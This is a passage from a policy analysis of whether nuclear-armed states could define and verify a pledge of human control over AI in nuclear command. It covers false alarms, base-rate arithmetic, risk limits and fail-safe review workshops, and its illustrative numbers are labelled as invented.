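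False reports would be the hardest problem for any of these measures. Indian television carried invented stories during the fighting, and the Pakistani government made claims that the Stimson Center considered fictitious, including one about Indian missiles landing near Amritsar, in India. A common message format would let one government deny a rumour to another, but it would be of little use when a government was spreading the rumour itself.

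A pledge limited to launch decisions would therefore cover AI inside nuclear command, where neither India nor Pakistan is known to have automated anything. It would leave out the surveillance, precision weapons, drones and false reports that worry the region's analysts more and that caused most of the trouble in 2022 and 2025. To cover these, the seven states would have to discuss conventional forces, which Pakistan wants limited and India says it needs against China.

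## Whether a pledge of human control can be defined and checked

A pledge of human control might not change much, even inside nuclear command. The seven governments could sign the same sentence, keep running different systems, and have no way to check on one another.

### One sentence, several systems

A government could promise that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and very different systems would keep that promise. In one, officers examine the original satellite and radar data before anyone advises the leader. In another, the officers and the leader see only the software's conclusion, such as "attack probable". In a third, the software recommends a launch and the leader has a few seconds to confirm it.

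In November 1979, American warning computers showed a huge Soviet attack because a simulated one had got into the live system. Officers had access to the raw satellite data. Within minutes, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, they had reviewed it, checked with the early-warning radars and found no sign of missiles. Even so, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, said he had been a minute away from calling President Jimmy Carter to recommend retaliation, according to the Arms Control Association.

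Officers who see only a conclusion cannot make that check, and people with seconds to act may not try. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that American Patriot air defences shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. A leader considering nuclear retaliation would have only slightly longer than a Patriot crew. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that a US president might have less than 20 minutes, and missiles fired between India and Pakistan would arrive sooner.

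A machine with a human "in the loop" generally waits for a person's approval, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. Su and colleagues found that each country has its own understanding of human control and might take it to mean either arrangement.

UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons have produced more detail. According to a 2024 UN report cited by Su and colleagues, operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation, and must be able to limit its targets, change its mission and switch it off. Some of this applies poorly to nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so all control has to come before launch, and it depends on what the leader knows and how much time the leader has to think.

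In those talks, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement". Britain says the right amount depends on the context. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, came closer to the other six governments' position in December 2024, when he told a newspaper that replacing a human in decisions on nuclear use was "currently impractical". But his remark was not a promise to other states, and "currently" leaves room for a change of position.

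Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed his proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

A useful definition would also specify whether the person is allowed to refuse. Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 alarm to be false, broke protocol by not passing it on, and Chatham House notes that he was officially reprimanded. If he had followed protocol, he would have passed on a false alarm, and there would still have been a human in the loop.

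### How often an alarm would be genuine

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters what the person can see. Suppose a warning system catches 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of its other checks, and that one check in 100,000 coincides with a real attack.

Ten million checks would include 100 real attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. The remaining 9,999,900 checks would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be genuine. The system is right in 99.9 per cent of its checks, but attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms are false.

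The table changes one assumption at a time. The second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated.

| Change to the example | Chance that the alarm is genuine |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 per cent |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | About 9 per cent |
| A crisis makes a real attack a hundred times likelier | About 50 per cent |
| A second sensor also reports an attack | About 91 per cent |
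| A second sensor reports nothing | About 0.01 per cent |

An officer who can only believe or disbelieve the alarm adds little protection. Nearly every alarm would be false, but an officer who dismissed them all would miss a real attack. A second sensor helps far more, because the officer can check whether the two agree. That check is lost if one program merges the data from both sensors and displays a single verdict.

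Better software would help but not solve the problem. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, ten alarms in eleven would still be false, and officers might trust them more because they were rarer. AI could also give leaders evidence that an alert is false, a use discussed in an article in War on the Rocks. A definition of human control that kept AI out of warning systems altogether would rule out this use.

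How likely a leader thinks an attack is before the alarm sounds matters as much as the quality of the sensors. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats this as a Bayesian updating problem, in which probability means a degree of belief. A leader's belief will depend largely on politics.

*Those ICBM false alarms?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that US warning systems produced 147 false alarms in 18 months, about two a week, and that four led to preliminary steps to protect the country's strategic forces. The figures came from *Report on Recent False Alerts*, a Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980) that followed a false warning caused by a faulty computer chip. Few of the alarms led to action, which is encouraging, but the officers could compare several sources, so their record is a poor guide to how people would do with only an AI assessment.

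False alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), so new systems need particular care. China is building up its early warning system, and India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy a long-range radar. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China, unlike the United States, probably does not require confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, and that it hopes technology, including AI, will reduce false alarms. They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. If they are right, China could keep a pledge of human control without changing anything and still run a serious risk of acting on a false alarm.

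### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms control treaties usually limit objects that inspectors can count. A missile silo takes a long time to build, satellites can photograph it, and inspectors can visit it. Warning software is harder to check, because a government could show inspectors one version and install another after they left. The government would also have good reason to refuse them access, since anyone who studied the code might learn how to attack it.

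Human control depends on much that even a complete inspection of the code would miss, such as how officers train and what happens to those who doubt an alarm. In their 2024 War on the Rocks article *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center conclude that there is no simple way to verify pledges of human control, even if every nuclear-armed state made one.

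Autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because other states may be able to see the vehicle. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on them and raise concerns about Russia's Poseidon, an underwater drone reportedly designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a government could otherwise relabel a nuclear drone as a conventional one. Outsiders would still struggle to tell how autonomous the vehicle was.

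### What governments could offer instead

Governments could publish their rules on human control. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Other countries cannot enforce an American law, but Congress can ask whether the military is following it. Such a law is less reassuring in countries where legislators and journalists have little access to the armed forces. A published rule would be more informative if it also specified what the decision-maker must be able to see and what happens when sensors disagree.

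They could also compare how they test software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the United States publish research on fail-safe protocols for AI where this would not harm its security, and do some of it with other countries. The seven could, for example, describe exercises in which testers feed false data to warning software and see whether officers notice.

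Another option is to keep AI tools physically separate from the equipment that sends and carries out launch orders. A fault in the assessment software could then affect the weapons only if a person acted on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies planning and predictive maintenance as promising uses of AI, and neither needs a connection to launch equipment. But separation would not stop a leader from following bad advice, and other governments would be unable to verify most of it.

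### A limit on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan suggest limiting the risk itself, by keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million a year. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear regulation, where an American regulator can specify a result and let the operator decide how to achieve it. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the chance of a large radioactive release to be below one in a million for each year a reactor ran.

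To estimate that risk, analysts would take a fault and work out the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. In another invented example, false threat data enters the system once every ten years on average. Backup systems miss it one time in 100, officers miss it one time in 100, and the leader acts on it one time in 100. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of one in 10 million a year, which is exactly the limit. If the officers see only the software's conclusion and miss half the errors, the risk rises to one in 200,000.

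This approach distinguishes between systems that a simple pledge treats alike, and it would also cover faults that have nothing to do with AI. However, the risks are hard to estimate. Hellman, who has applied such methods to nuclear deterrence, notes that a reactor's cooling pump either works or fails, while crises vary in severity and human behaviour affects the risk in many ways. He thinks even estimates accurate to one or two orders of magnitude can be useful. But with an error of two orders of magnitude, a risk estimated at one in 10 million could actually be one in 100,000, so a government could not be confident that it had met the limit.

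Saltini and Pan accept that the risk may be impossible to measure with confidence, and that even the lowest achievable figure may be too high. They argue that trying to measure it would still expose the weakness of a bare promise. The method would probably be more useful inside each government, as a way to find weak safeguards, than as a number for seven governments to declare, because none could check another's calculations without learning its secrets.

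Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree first and then bring in others through the P5 process and the NPT reviews. That route would leave out India and Pakistan. Saltini and Pan also suggest the REAIM summits for a wider group, but a forum of seven could discuss the methods in a smaller group.

### Fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe reviews are the most developed of these alternatives. They cover the whole nuclear enterprise, including its suppliers, staff, communications and weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives three examples of the safeguards involved: coded locks on weapons, physical switches that prevent detonation, and a rule that no one person can launch or detonate a weapon.

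The model is an American review held from 1990 to 1992, part of which the government later declassified. Congress ordered a second review in December 2021, and it ended in 2024, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. That review examined AI, but its findings remain secret. The Biden administration worried that if it published them, other countries would be expected to publish theirs and so would be discouraged from holding reviews.

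The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has supported workshops on the idea with experts from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. With the American participants, that covers every country in the proposed forum except Russia. Definitions were a problem here too, because "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese (NTI, 2025). Participants in the Chinese workshops were still interested in raising the subject in the P5 process, and NTI (2026) reports that this interest was strong at the 2025 meeting.

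Former American and Pakistani officials and experts held their first workshop online on 12 March 2025. The Americans recommended that reviewers have no current operational duties, so that they could see the whole system afresh, and that staff be able to report faults without punishment. The Pakistanis asked how a government could prove to others that it had completed a review if the results stayed secret. They also worried that a rival might exploit any weakness they disclosed. According to NTI, they thought such measures would be credible only with bilateral or multilateral arrangements.

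The Americans replied that each government could decide what to disclose, including whether a review had taken place. This makes reviews easy to start, because they need no treaty or inspection, but it doesn't answer the Pakistanis' question. A government could partly answer it by publishing the review's terms of reference and the list of topics examined. The declassified American report from 1992 includes both.

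The second workshop, on 20 and 21 May 2026, was a Track 1.5 meeting, which brings together officials and outside experts. Participants discussed how AI and other technologies might leave leaders less time to decide, and suggested smaller reviews, each covering one technology, between the full reviews. The American findings on AI may need such an update because the technology has changed so much since 2024. NTI reports that Pakistan already examines its safeguards internally, but that only a few people see the risks across the whole system from day to day. The organisers plan another full meeting in 2027.

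India had its own workshop in New Delhi on 4 February 2025, where former American officials met current and former Indian officials and experts from both countries. The Indian participants generally saw value in independent reviews but argued that India's posture was less risky than America's, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). They said that India's no-first-use pledge let it keep its forces at low alert, with warheads stored apart from missiles. That argument will weaken if India stores more missiles with their warheads attached. No later round with India has come to light.

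Some retired commanders in both countries support reviews. In February 2026 Amit Sharma, a former head of India's Strategic Forces Command, and Jehangir Karamat, a former Pakistani army chief, both signed the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), which called for stronger safeguards. It also asked the five recognised nuclear powers to endorse fail-safe measures jointly around that year's Review Conference, but there is no public sign that they did.

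### The value of a promise nobody can check

A pledge could still influence what governments build. An officer who opposed an automated launch system could cite the pledge, and a minister who approved the system would have to explain why the country was breaking it. A pledge might also ease a rival's fear that a machine could fire without orders. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* recommends that the United States work with other nuclear-armed states on such commitments as an interim measure, to build wider agreement. Su and colleagues note that no autonomous nuclear system is thought to be in operation, so governments could rule such systems out without having to dismantle any.

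Critics answer that the pledge addresses a danger few governments were likely to create and distracts from the ones they face. Saltini and Pan say that without a limit on the risk, promises to keep humans in the loop provide "little more than an illusion of safety". Su and colleagues warn that a commitment without definitions, accountability and technical benchmarks may not protect anyone. Officials from some states without nuclear weapons object that praising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

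False comfort would do the most harm if governments made the pledge and then neglected their safeguards. The United States promised human control in 2022 and still completed a review that covered AI. This is only weak evidence that a pledge does not lead to neglect, because it comes from one country and Congress had ordered the review before the promise.

If all seven governments made the same general pledge, it would probably change little at first, since six have already said something similar. A promise that leaders would have access to the original data, wait for a second independent sensor and protect officers who questioned an alarm would require more of them. China might have to change its procedures, if Richter and Tom are right about them. Pakistan, which fears losing its weapons in a first strike, might refuse to wait for a second sensor. The other governments would at least learn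 more about how each system works from those objections than from another signature on the general pledge.
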